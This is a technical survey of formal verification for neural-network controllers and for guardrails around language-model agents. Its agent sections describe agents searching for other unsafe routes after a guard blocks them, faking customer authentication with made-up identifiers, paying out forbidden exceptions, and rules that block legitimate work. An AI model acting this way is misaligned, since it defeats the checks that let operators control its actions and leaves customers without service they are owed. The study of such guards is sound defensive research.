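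The companion paper on Lyapunov barrier certificates went further, proving both that the craft eventually docks and that it obeys a speed limit of 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 for each metre of distance. The usual kind of learned certificate succeeded only once, for starting positions within 1 metre in each coordinate. Fixing the certificate's values in advance on the goal and the unsafe states extended this to 3 metres. Chaining controllers in five stages, so that each brings the craft into the region covered by the next one's certificate, extended it to 11 metres and took a little over 5.7 hours of computing. The guarantee of eventual docking is weak, though, because with the study's ε of 10⁻⁷, the conditions alone would allow V to take ten million steps to fall by 1. In simulation, comparable controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps.

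Two papers from late 2026 also study docking. Kresse and colleagues made small repairs to three learned controllers, then certified their behaviour until docking. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) used a linear control law in flight instead of a network. A language model or a classical optimiser proposes the law's numbers and its certificate, exact arithmetic checks them in milliseconds, and the best designs receive proofs in Lean. In one experiment, every run that kept certified candidates during the search produced new certified designs. When the search ignored certificates, they could be found afterwards for only 2 of 9,399 controllers. Like the redesign of 2024, this suggests that teams should plan for verification before they train or tune a controller.

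### What the tools could prove in 2026

The annual ARCH-COMP event includes a category for systems with neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| System | State variables | Control steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
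| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | CORA (33 seconds) and CROWN-Reach (58 minutes) proved it |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Three tools found a violation |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | CROWN-Reach (135 seconds) and CORA (412 seconds) proved it |
| Robot navigation, training on sets of states | 4 | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | 500 | CORA proved it for a smaller set of initial states |
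| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Open; JuliaReach proved it for half the range of initial velocities |

The controllers in these systems are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers for single networks have handled networks with millions of parameters. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025 and the verdicts hardly changed, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some benchmarks.

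The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a property is to prove. Two tools proved the quadrotor's property with 12 variables, while docking and pole balancing have four each and remain unproved for their full initial sets. Pole balancing needs 500 control steps, each of which can loosen the bounds. CORA's proof for it covers only 40% of the width of each initial range, or about 2.6% of the original volume. For docking, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, and CORA's computed set grew uncontrollably although simulated runs looked stable. The training method also affects difficulty. CORA verified the navigation controller trained on sets of states about 180 times faster than the other controller for the same task.

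The verdicts in such results can mislead without the details behind them. In the double-pendulum benchmark, the "more robust" controller fails, but its specification is tighter than the one the "less robust" controller satisfies. For attitude control, three tools proved the property, but the result for the fourth, immrax, is "falsified" in the results table and "verified" in the text.

### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

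When chance affects what happens next, it is often best to ask how likely a failure is. A Markov decision process gives the probabilities of the possible next states for every state and action. A trained policy fixes the action in each state, which turns the process into a Markov chain, where only chance decides the next state. A program can build the chain by starting from the initial state, running the policy network to get its action, adding the possible next states, and repeating this for each new state until no more appear.

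Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor. Under its policy, it reaches its goal with probability 0.9 and drifts towards some stairs with probability 0.1. Near the stairs, it returns to the corridor with probability 0.95 and falls with probability 0.05. The specification is P≤0.01 [F fall], which means that the probability of ever falling is at most 1%. If p is that probability from the corridor, then

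p = 0.1 × (0.95p + 0.05)

so p is about 0.0055 and the specification holds. If retraining made the robot move faster near the stairs and raised the chance of falling there to 0.15, p would be about 0.016 and the specification would fail. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm solve systems of equations like this one for much larger chains.

The number of states is the main obstacle. Dividing each of the four docking variables into 100 intervals gives 100 million cells, and doing the same for the quadrotor's 12 gives 10²⁴. The cells also approximate the real system, so a sound analysis has to add the approximation error to the model or tighten the specification to allow for it. Temporal specifications enlarge the chain further. To check that a car brakes within five steps of seeing a pedestrian, the model checker has to track how many steps have passed since the sighting, so it needs several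 copies of each state. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system.

### Neural networks as proofs

Certificates avoid listing the states, but a barrier certificate covers only safety, and a Lyapunov function covers only reaching a goal. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that must keep revisiting two offices forever. Neither kind of certificate expresses this requirement directly.

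Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, train a network as the certificate for any property in linear temporal logic. They first translate the negated specification into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run and marks some of its own states as accepting. The run violates the specification exactly when the automaton can pass through accepting states infinitely often. The network V assigns a number to each combination of system state and automaton state, and it must meet two conditions:

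- No step increases V.
- Every step from an accepting state lowers V.

V cannot fall forever, so the automaton can leave accepting states only finitely often, and no run violates the specification.

Suppose a robot walks around a loop of eight rooms, one of which is an office, and must keep returning to the office. A violation is a run in which, from some point on, the robot never enters the office. The automaton that accepts such runs starts in a waiting state. At any moment it may switch to an accepting state, where it can stay only while the robot is outside the office. Let V be 8 in the waiting state and the number of steps left to the office in the accepting state. After the switch, V falls by 1 with every step and reaches 0 at the office, where the automaton has to stop. The automaton therefore cannot stay in the accepting state forever, so the robot always returns to the office.

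Training fits V to sample runs, and a solver then checks the two conditions over all states, one step at a time, so the proof doesn't depend on trusting the network that supplies V. On 194 hardware-design tasks, this method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial model checker for any time limit under five hours, and 60% more than the academic tool ABC. The tested systems were digital circuits with exactly known behaviour, so these figures don't show how well the method would work for learned controllers.

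*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys extensions to systems that involve chance. The certificates for these systems are supermartingales, functions whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. If such a function is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state, the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most its starting value. For the original delivery robot, let V be 0 at the goal, 1 after a fall, 0.006 in the corridor and 0.056 near the stairs. The expected next value is 0.0056 from the corridor and 0.0557 from the stairs, so V never rises on average. The chance of a fall starting from the corridor is therefore at most 0.6%, and the proof didn't require solving for p. Abate notes that the field still needs well-maintained software and methods that scale.

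### What the environment model decides

All of these proofs assume that f describes the real environment or over-estimates what it can do. An ARCH-COMP benchmark related to ACAS Xu, in which a network tells a pilot to climb or descend, shows how much the result can depend on this assumption. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above an intruder and is descending, and the specification requires it to stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten steps. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the property for a pilot who always picks the middle of the allowed accelerations. With the same network, they found a violation for a pilot who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Even the second pilot model may miss violations, because the worst choice at one step can change the advice that follows and so may not be the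 worst over ten steps.

Verification results can also depend on how the model treats time. Three tools proved the single-pendulum benchmark for a controller that updates its action every 0.05 seconds. The tool immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously, found a run that breaks the specification. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that their ranking of the best designs for pursuing a moving target changed when they changed how the model advances from one time step to the next.

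When nobody can write down a trustworthy f, engineers can turn to conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only sample runs. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, explain how to apply it to controllers. Engineers record K runs and give each a score R, for example the largest amount by which the craft exceeded its speed limit, with a negative score if it always stayed below. They choose a failure probability δ and let C be the p-th smallest score, where

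p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 - δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The score R⁰ of a new run then satisfies

Prob(R⁰ ≤ C) ≥ 1 - δ

With 999 runs and δ = 0.01, p is 990. If the 990th smallest score is -0.02, the next run will stay at least 0.02 metres per second below the limit with a probability of at least 99%, even though up to nine of the recorded runs may have exceeded the limit. The method needs at least 99 runs for this δ, because with fewer, p would be larger than the number of runs.

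This guarantee works for networks of any size, but unlike a proof, it applies only to one new run drawn in the same way as the recorded ones. It no longer holds if the craft starts from other places or if engineers retrain the controller. If the runs come from a simulator, the simulator's errors carry over to the guarantee. The probability covers the choice of recorded runs as well as the new one, so an unlucky sample can give a limit that is too low. A controller that always fails from one rare starting point can still pass.

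The two approaches disagreed about a car controller that Kresse and colleagues tested. The controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, which by the formula above supports a guarantee of about 99.9% that the next run will be safe. Reachability analysis could not certify the same controller and indicated a possible collision after three steps. The simulated runs almost never visited some of the regions involved. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the simulations had missed a rare failure or the computed sets were too wide.

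## Checking agents built on language models

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action and carries it out. The action is often a tool call, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The agent and its tools form a closed loop like those in the previous section, with the language model as the policy and the tools' databases as the environment.

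Nobody can verify the language model itself in the way that engineers verify a small controller. The best verifier left more than a third of its queries unsolved on transformers with about 70,000 parameters, and the models that run agents have billions. The input is a conversation that can contain any text, including text an attacker wrote, so there is no natural set X to prove anything about. The model also samples its answers at random. If it makes a forbidden call in one conversation out of 100,000, a company that handles a million conversations should expect about ten with such a call.

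Engineers therefore treat the model as a source of arbitrary proposals and check what surrounds it. They can check a plan, the list of actions an agent commits to before acting. They can also check a trace, the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. A third option is to check the state machine around the model, often called a workflow graph, which determines which step may follow which. Tool calls suit these checks because a program can read their names and arguments. The resulting guarantees don't depend on the model, so they still hold if someone replaces it with a worse one, but they don't cover the prose the agent writes to the customer.

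### One policy as a formula

Take the policy "authenticate before reading a customer record". With G for "always" and O for "at some earlier step", it becomes

G(read_record ⇒ O authenticate)

Written out over the positions t of a trace, this is

∀t: tool(t) = read_record ⇒ ∃t′ < t: tool(t′) = authenticate

| Trace | Calls in order | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | authenticate (returns customer 17), read_record(17) | Holds |
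| B | read_record(17), authenticate (returns customer 17) | Fails at the first call |
| C | authenticate (returns customer 17), read_record(18) | Holds |
| D | export_orders(18) | Holds |

The formula gives the right verdict on traces A and B, but it wrongly accepts trace C, in which customer 17 sees customer 18's record. Adding the condition result(t′) = customer(t) fixes this and also rules out failed logins, which return no customer number.

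The problem in trace D is harder to fix. Suppose export_orders returns the same names and addresses as read_record. The trace contains no call to read_record, so the formula holds, and a correct verifier will find no violation while the data leaks. The rule should cover every tool that returns customer data, so somebody has to label the tools and keep the labels up to date. Even accurate labels may not be enough, because *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that an allowed tool can break a policy through its arguments, the resources it reaches or the state in which it runs. For example, a tool that runs arbitrary database queries can reach any data in the database.

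The authentication can also be fake. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) describes a simulated customer who was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the lookup succeeded. A formula about the order of calls can hold on such a trace even though the customer never identified themselves. Catching this requires tracking where each argument came from. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the agent's claims. One of its rules allows payments only to recipients whom the user named or who appear in the transaction history.

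### Before, during and after execution

| When the check runs | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Before execution | Every run of the plan or workflow meets the specification | The agent follows the plan, and the model of the tools is right |
| During execution | The agent never executes a call that breaks a rule | Every call goes through the check, which sees the tools' current state |
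| After execution | Any violation in the recorded runs comes to light | The logs are complete |

Dantas and colleagues describe AgentProof, which extracts workflow graphs from four popular agent frameworks and checks them before the agents run. This takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a policy about human approval. Engineers can also test their rules before any agent runs. *MANTRA* (2026) uses the solver Z3 to search traces of bounded length for one that complies with the policy checks but violates the tools' preconditions. Such a trace shows that the checks and the model of the tools are inconsistent.

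Many agents have no complete plan to check, because they choose each step after seeing the result of the last. They can still be checked during execution, but such a check can use only what has already happened and the proposed call, so it can stop a refund that comes too early but can't make the agent send the receipt afterwards. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) addresses such omitted steps by compiling the policy into a workflow graph and using it to tell the agent what to do next.

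A check after execution can judge whole runs, including whether the receipt ever went out, but by then the harm is done.

Some systems combine these checks. VeriGuard proves properties of policy code in advance and then runs that code as a filter on the agent's actions. Yu and colleagues point out that a language model still translates the agent's data into the code's arguments at every check, so the proof covers only what happens after that translation.

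### How Agent-C restricts generation

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, which checks each tool call before the agent executes it. Developers write rules with predicates such as Before, After and Forall. For example, the rule for reading an order requires an earlier, successful email lookup that returned the order's owner. Agent-C translates the rules into first-order formulas much like the one over t and t′ above.

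When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of the trace would comply with the rules. Under the rule "after opening a file, close it", opening a file is allowed because the agent can close it later. Under a rule that requires a login before reading an order, reading an order without an earlier login is never allowed, because no later action can satisfy the rule. Agent-C lets a call through only if Z3 finds a compliant continuation, so a solver timeout also blocks the call.

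When Agent-C blocks a call from an open-weight model, it rewinds the generated text to the start of the tool's name and samples again. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole call and prompts again. If the retries run out, it records an error message that the model sees at the next step. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks within policy with rewinding and 37% with prompting again, which generated about two-thirds more output.

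Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each cell gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
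| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |

The Agent-C paper also adds 34 adversarial tasks, in which the user wants something the policy forbids. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 4 of the 17 retail adversarial tasks and carried out the harmful goal in 5. With Agent-C, no model carried out a harmful goal. The paper's main figures for the models without Agent-C, 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5, combine ordinary and adversarial tasks, so they mostly understate how well these models follow the policy on ordinary retail tasks.

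The 100% follows from the design. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies and Agent-C lets a call through, the longer trace complies too. The experiments confirm that the implementation does this, and their more informative result is that task completion rose as well. The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Nothing else changes the tools' data between the check and the call. In a real shop, a second agent might be editing the same order.
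- The developers' functions for looking up that data, such as who owns an order, are correct.
- The trace contains tool calls and not the conversation. Where a policy requires the customer's consent, the agent calls a special tool that records it. A model that calls this tool without having obtained consent still satisfies the formula.
- A session can end in an error state with required calls still missing, and the theorem about complete runs excludes such sessions.

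Conformance is also a poor measure of usefulness, since an agent that refuses every request conforms perfectly. GPT-5 with Agent-C followed the airline policy every time but left 57% of the tasks unfinished. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) therefore recommends testing conformance and usefulness separately.

### Blocking and task completion

The broadest evidence on agent safeguards is the systematic review by Dantas and colleagues. They searched six databases in May 2026, and one person screened 71 records. They included 38 studies. In September, three authors screened the results of a repeated search and agreed unanimously on 32 of 37 records. The repeated search returned only 13 of the original 38 studies and found ten apparently eligible ones that the first search had missed. The review is therefore better read as a sample of the field than as a census.

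Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating how far a reported figure is likely to be from the truth. They rated seven claims Very Low, the lowest grade, and two Moderate. These grades are fairly generous, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High, whereas observational studies start at Low under GRADE's guidelines.

*ProbGuard* (2025) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and intervenes when it predicts a violation. In a study of household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% while the agents completed 80.4% of their tasks. Its predictions are less reliable when new runs differ from the recorded ones. Dantas and colleagues found no study that compares this approach with strict blocking on the same tasks.

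Sah and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench, with and without a verifier that knew the policy. Dantas and colleagues report in their review that blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and completed in most settings. They call this the most consequential finding from any single study they reviewed, and explain that agents looked for other unsafe routes after a block.

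| Model and tasks | Completed safely, without → with verifier | Completed at all, without → with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 21.5% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.7% → 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% → 2.9% | 4.9% → 5.5% |

Safe completion was already close to zero when nothing was blocked, so blocking can't have caused the low rate. The verifier did increase token use, by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8.

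The 94% applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, and it is measured per proposed call, while safe completion requires a whole run without a violation. If the verifier independently caught each forbidden proposal with 94% probability, at least one would get through in 46% of runs containing ten such proposals. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway, though this happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs. Most retail violations by GPT-OSS-20B involved made-up identifiers, and Sah and colleagues note that a verifier that only reads text has difficulty determining where an identifier came from.

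Other experiments show that blocking actions can lower or raise task completion. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, a guard model called DynaGuard cut the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-32B completed within policy from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. Yu and colleagues repaired an inactive rule for an agent that uses a workplace chat tool. Successful attacks fell from 15 of 105 to none, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The repaired rule refused any action on a target the user had not named, and many legitimate tasks require the agent to find the target by reading messages. On airline tasks, their gate cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the calls that change data, and the agent completed more tasks reliably over repeated attempts.

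How much blocking reduces task completion therefore depends on how precisely the rule separates forbidden calls from legitimate ones, and on whether the agent can find a permitted alternative. These studies used different simulated customers and definitions of a violation, so their completion rates are not directly comparable. For example, Agent-C's authentication rule accepts any email address that belongs to the order's owner, even if the model guessed it.

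### What a policy update costs

If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, an engineer can replace one rule without retraining the model, and the gate will enforce the new rule on the next call. Rechecking a workflow graph takes seconds. Most of the work is making sure that the new rule does what people intended and that the old one has been fully removed.

Yu and colleagues show how a new rule can fail. They used a language model to turn written policies into rules for their gate. The model turned the instruction to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could proceed. A simple program fixed the rule by exempting any tool that can satisfy it. The program's checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate rules for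 the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop. However, the program checks each rule for deadlock separately, so it can miss a deadlock in which one rule blocks a tool that another needs.

Yu and colleagues look for rules that work but forbid the wrong thing by replaying them over old transcripts and counting the calls in successful runs that the rules would have refused. One policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule instead forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, and would have refused 47 of 49 legitimate requests. Replay takes very little compute, but after a real policy change some refusals are intended. If the refund period is now 14 days, the new rule should refuse refunds that were made on day 20 in the old transcripts, and a person has to separate these refusals from mistakes.

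New rules can also contradict old ones. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as two rules that give opposite decisions on at least one event. For example, "refuse to send confidential data outside the company" conflicts with "allow sending data to auditors" if an auditor can be external. The system describes each event with fields that take values from fixed lists, so a program can find every conflict and return an event that triggers it. A language model proposes changes to the rules during deployment, and the program rejects any version with a conflict. Overturning earlier correct decisions counts against a version but doesn't rule it out.

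Without this verifier, the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed refusals and needless ones, fell by 0.13 from about 0.86. The guarantee applies only after a language model has filled in the fields. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness". If the model marks a confidential file as public, the rules will reliably make the wrong decision.

Policies that don't contradict each other can together stop an agent that none of them would stop alone. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) combines the risk scores p₁, p₂, … from separate policies into a total of 1 - (1 - p₁)(1 - p₂)…. Suppose the system stops the agent when the total exceeds 0.6. Two policies that each give a score of 0.3 produce a total of 0.51, which is below the threshold, but a third with the same score raises the total to about 0.66 and stops the agent.

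Old rules may stay in force by accident. At a financial firm described in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), the compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants with high credit scores. The agent kept requiring the check because the new document was still waiting for human approval. The remedy was to send affected cases to human reviewers until the document was approved.

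*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of policy updates. Coding agents built customer-support agents from company documents and updated them as policies changed over six stages. In the airline setting, support agents that searched the raw documents did 11 to 13 percentage points worse on changed rules than on new ones. The gap was 3 to 7 points for agents that used notes rewritten at each stage. Even when an agent had every rule it needed, its success rate fell from about 70% to about a third once six or more outdated versions had accumulated.

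Clearly dated drafts that contradicted current policy did little harm in a small document collection, because the coding agents read every document and discarded the drafts. Missing information did more harm. When the researchers deleted the clause assigning audit-log exports to a team, the support agents from six of the seven builders failed every ticket that depended on it, sending the requests to a team named only in a retired note.

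Most of these support agents were given their rules as text, but nothing enforced them. When ineligible customers politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid out, even with the governing rule in their files. Most of the few that refused were designed to run step-by-step checks before a payment. *SafePyramid* (2026) found a related weakness in models that judge conversations against a written policy. The 10 frontier models and 5 specialised guard models it tested were far from reliable, especially when rules depended on each other. Editing the text that a model reads is the easiest way to update a policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the new version.

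A rule in a shared gate, by contrast, changes for all agents at once, including those in conversations that began under the old rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends recording the active policy version at every step, so that auditors can judge each call by the rules in force when the agent made it.

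## Checking the proof and the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. When it reports a counterexample, anyone can check the result by running the network on that input. But a "proved" verdict covers infinitely many inputs, so no single run can confirm it. Repeating the verification with the same tool would also repeat any bug that affected the first result.

Proofs can also be very long. Unless NP equals coNP, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof. A long proof can still be much easier to check than to find, because the checker doesn't have to search.

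### Certificates for "proved"

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, extended the verifier Marabou so that it writes a certificate for each "proved" verdict. The certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a case split on a ReLU, and each leaf holds multipliers that show its case is impossible.

The multipliers rely on Farkas' lemma, a classical result about linear constraints. Suppose some variables have upper and lower limits and must satisfy several linear equations, each written with 0 on the right. The equations have no solution within the limits if and only if we can multiply each equation by a number and add the results to get a left side that is negative for all values within the limits.

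Take the small network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2), with both inputs between -1 and 1, and ask whether y can reach 2.5. Let h1 be the output of the first ReLU. If both ReLUs are active, the network satisfies two equations:

x1 + x2 - h1 = 0

x1 - x2 + h1 - y = 0

Each equation has solutions on its own. The second holds, for example, when x1 = 1, x2 = -1, h1 = 0.5 and y = 2.5. The certificate for this leaf consists of the multipliers 1 and 1, which give

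2·x1 - y = 0

Since x1 is at most 1 and y is at least 2.5, the left side is at most -0.5 and cannot be 0, so the case is impossible.

If a bug made the verifier write 1 and 2 instead, the left side of the sum would be 3·x1 - x2 + h1 - 2y. This can be as large as 1, because h1 can reach 2, so the checker would reject the leaf. Wrong multipliers can make a checker reject a true result but not accept a false one.

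If the first ReLU is inactive, y equals the output of the second. The proof then needs the fact that this output is at most 2, which follows from x1 - x2 being at most 2. Farkas' lemma doesn't cover such facts about ReLUs, so the certificate records them as lemmas, each with the rule that justifies it. The checker confirms that the tree starts from the right query, that every split covers both phases of a ReLU, that each lemma follows a permitted rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf give a contradiction.

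On 180 ACAS Xu queries, Marabou proved 113 properties, and their certificates had about 1.46 million leaves in total. The check failed at 77 leaves, in 16 of the queries. The solver cvc5, whose arithmetic is more reliable, then proved each of those 77 cases impossible in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even where its certificates were wrong. This suggests using a fast verifier to split up the problem and a slower, more reliable solver to settle the few leaves that fail the check.

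Producing certificates slowed Marabou by only 5.7% on average, but Isac and colleagues had turned off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce certificates, so the full slowdown was probably greater. The certificates also don't cover the step in which Marabou simplifies each query, which happens before it starts recording the proof. A bug in that step could lead to a correct proof of the wrong statement.

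### Smaller proofs and a proved checker

Certificates can be too big to store. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) found that ACAS Xu certificates contained an average of about 302,000 lists of multipliers, most of them for lemmas that the final proof never used.

Their method works backwards from each leaf. It finds the lemmas that the leaf's contradiction uses, then the lemmas those depend on, and deletes the rest. A second step finds lemmas that a contradiction uses but doesn't need. For example, suppose the left side at some leaf is at most -2, and one lemma contributes 1 of that by lowering a variable's upper limit from 1 to 0. Without the lemma, the left side would still be at most -1, so the contradiction would still hold.

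Together, the two steps cut the average ACAS Xu certificate to about 53,000 lists and cut the time to check it from 66 seconds to 8. Across six benchmarks, the best version of the method cut proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

The memory savings matter even more. With 16 GB of memory and a five-hour limit, the original version ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries and proved 82 properties. When Marabou deleted unused lemmas during the run, it never ran out of memory and proved 107, although 29 queries still timed out. The best competition tools, which produce no certificates, need under two minutes for each of nearly the same queries, though on more powerful machines. The proof-producing Marabou could handle only four of the competition's benchmarks, so certificates are not yet an option for most large networks.

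The checker can be wrong too. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, points out that the original checker was a C++ program with no formal guarantee and used rounded arithmetic. If it computed the left side at a leaf as -0.000000000001, the true value might be positive. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a theorem prover that can also run programs. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they proved it correct in the same language it runs in, so no translation error can arise between the proof and the program. Users still have to trust Imandra and give the checker the right query. A proved checker also lets proof assistants safely accept results from network verifiers, as many already do with results from general SMT solvers.

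### Networks inside a proof assistant

A certificate applies to a specific query and network file, and the file may not match the program that runs. If the file and the program pad the edges of an image differently, the proof is valid but concerns a different network from the one that runs.

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, try to close this gap by putting the whole process into Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Their library, TorchLean, stores a network as one graph of operations and can interpret its numbers in several ways. For the small network above, the interpretations would give the following.

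| Kind of number | Result for the small network | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | y = 1 at (0.5, 0) | Theorems |
| 32-bit floating-point numbers | The output of an actual run, including rounding | Running and training |
| Intervals | y between 0 and 4 on the whole square | Quick bounds |
| Linear bounds | y ≤ x1 + 2, so at most 3 | Tighter bounds |

Because all four use the same graph, nobody has to export the network to another format before verifying it. TorchLean also makes each array's dimensions part of its type, so Lean rejects a network whose layers have mismatched dimensions. George and colleagues proved that, for the operations TorchLean supports, its training code computes the correct derivatives of the whole graph, provided the derivative rule for each operation is correct.

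Lean is too slow to do the hard searching, so TorchLean can take results from outside solvers as certificates, which it checks before accepting. Linear bounds suit this well because a checker only has to confirm that each ReLU's lower slope is between 0 and 1 and redo the arithmetic.

TorchLean calls fast GPU routines through an interface, and George and colleagues state that they have not verified these routines. A theorem about a network that runs on a GPU therefore assumes that each routine computes what the graph specifies. Python, PyTorch and other programs that supply data or models are also outside the proof and are assumed to work correctly.

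Another obstacle is that merely writing a network down in a proof assistant may crash the software, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters (Daggitt, 2026). PyTorch also has more than 3,500 types of operation, and each one that a proof involves needs a definition.

A proof assistant can avoid loading the weights if most of the argument applies to every network with a certain property. Komendantskaya illustrates this with a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. Let v be the speed at which the gap closes and B a fixed braking rate. The proof has three parts:

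1. Whenever the gap is larger than v²/(2B), the network brakes at a rate of at least B.
2. Any network with this property still has it after the software converts metres and speeds to the scaled numbers that the network reads.
3. Any controller that brakes this hard from such a gap never hits the car in front.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be more than 6.25 metres. Only the first part depends on the network's particular weights and needs a network verifier. The other two remain valid if engineers retrain the network, as long as the new network passes the first.

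### Rounding in the deployed network

An exact checker removes rounding errors from the verification, but the deployed network still rounds. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives 0.93749994. A proof in exact arithmetic that SoftSign never decreases therefore does not hold for the 32-bit program.

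The order of operations matters too. Near 100 million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so a computer that adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million gets 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Software libraries choose the order for speed, so the same network file can give different outputs on different machines.

The usual remedy for rounding error is to leave a margin by proving a stricter bound than the specification requires. If a verifier has proved y ≤ 2 and the specification is y ≤ 2.5, rounding can cause a violation only if it adds more than 0.5 to the output. The engineer then has to bound the total rounding error of the deployed program for every order of operations it might use. Monotonicity leaves no room for a margin because it compares outputs that can be arbitrarily close together, so the specification has to permit a tiny drop, such as 0.000001.

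Another approach is to verify the deployed code directly. Software verifiers for C programs model the rounded arithmetic that the computer uses. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 programs, which ranged from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers in advance, either from how they had built the program or from trying every input. Trying every input is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

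On average, the verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and an incorrect one on 3%. They usually reached no verdict, and when they reached one, it was wrong about one time in five. Supplying code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference. The verifiers ran with their settings from a 2024 competition and may do better today. Most of them improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out, but the larger version has had a more moderate effect so far. For now, a proof in real numbers with a generous margin is usually more practical than verifying the code.

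### Catching wrong verdicts

The organisers of the annual competition do not know the right answer to most queries. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must produce a valid counterexample. If none does, the "proved" verdicts stand. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed when a counterexample is hard to find, which is when a proof would be most valuable.

Benchmarks with known answers help reveal bugs in verifiers. For example, exactly half of the competition's 100 logical formulas encoded as networks have a solution. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses 26 networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual searches miss. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. The 2025 competition included a version of it. Kaulen and colleagues note that every query in that version had a counterexample, so a "proved" verdict probably meant a bug.

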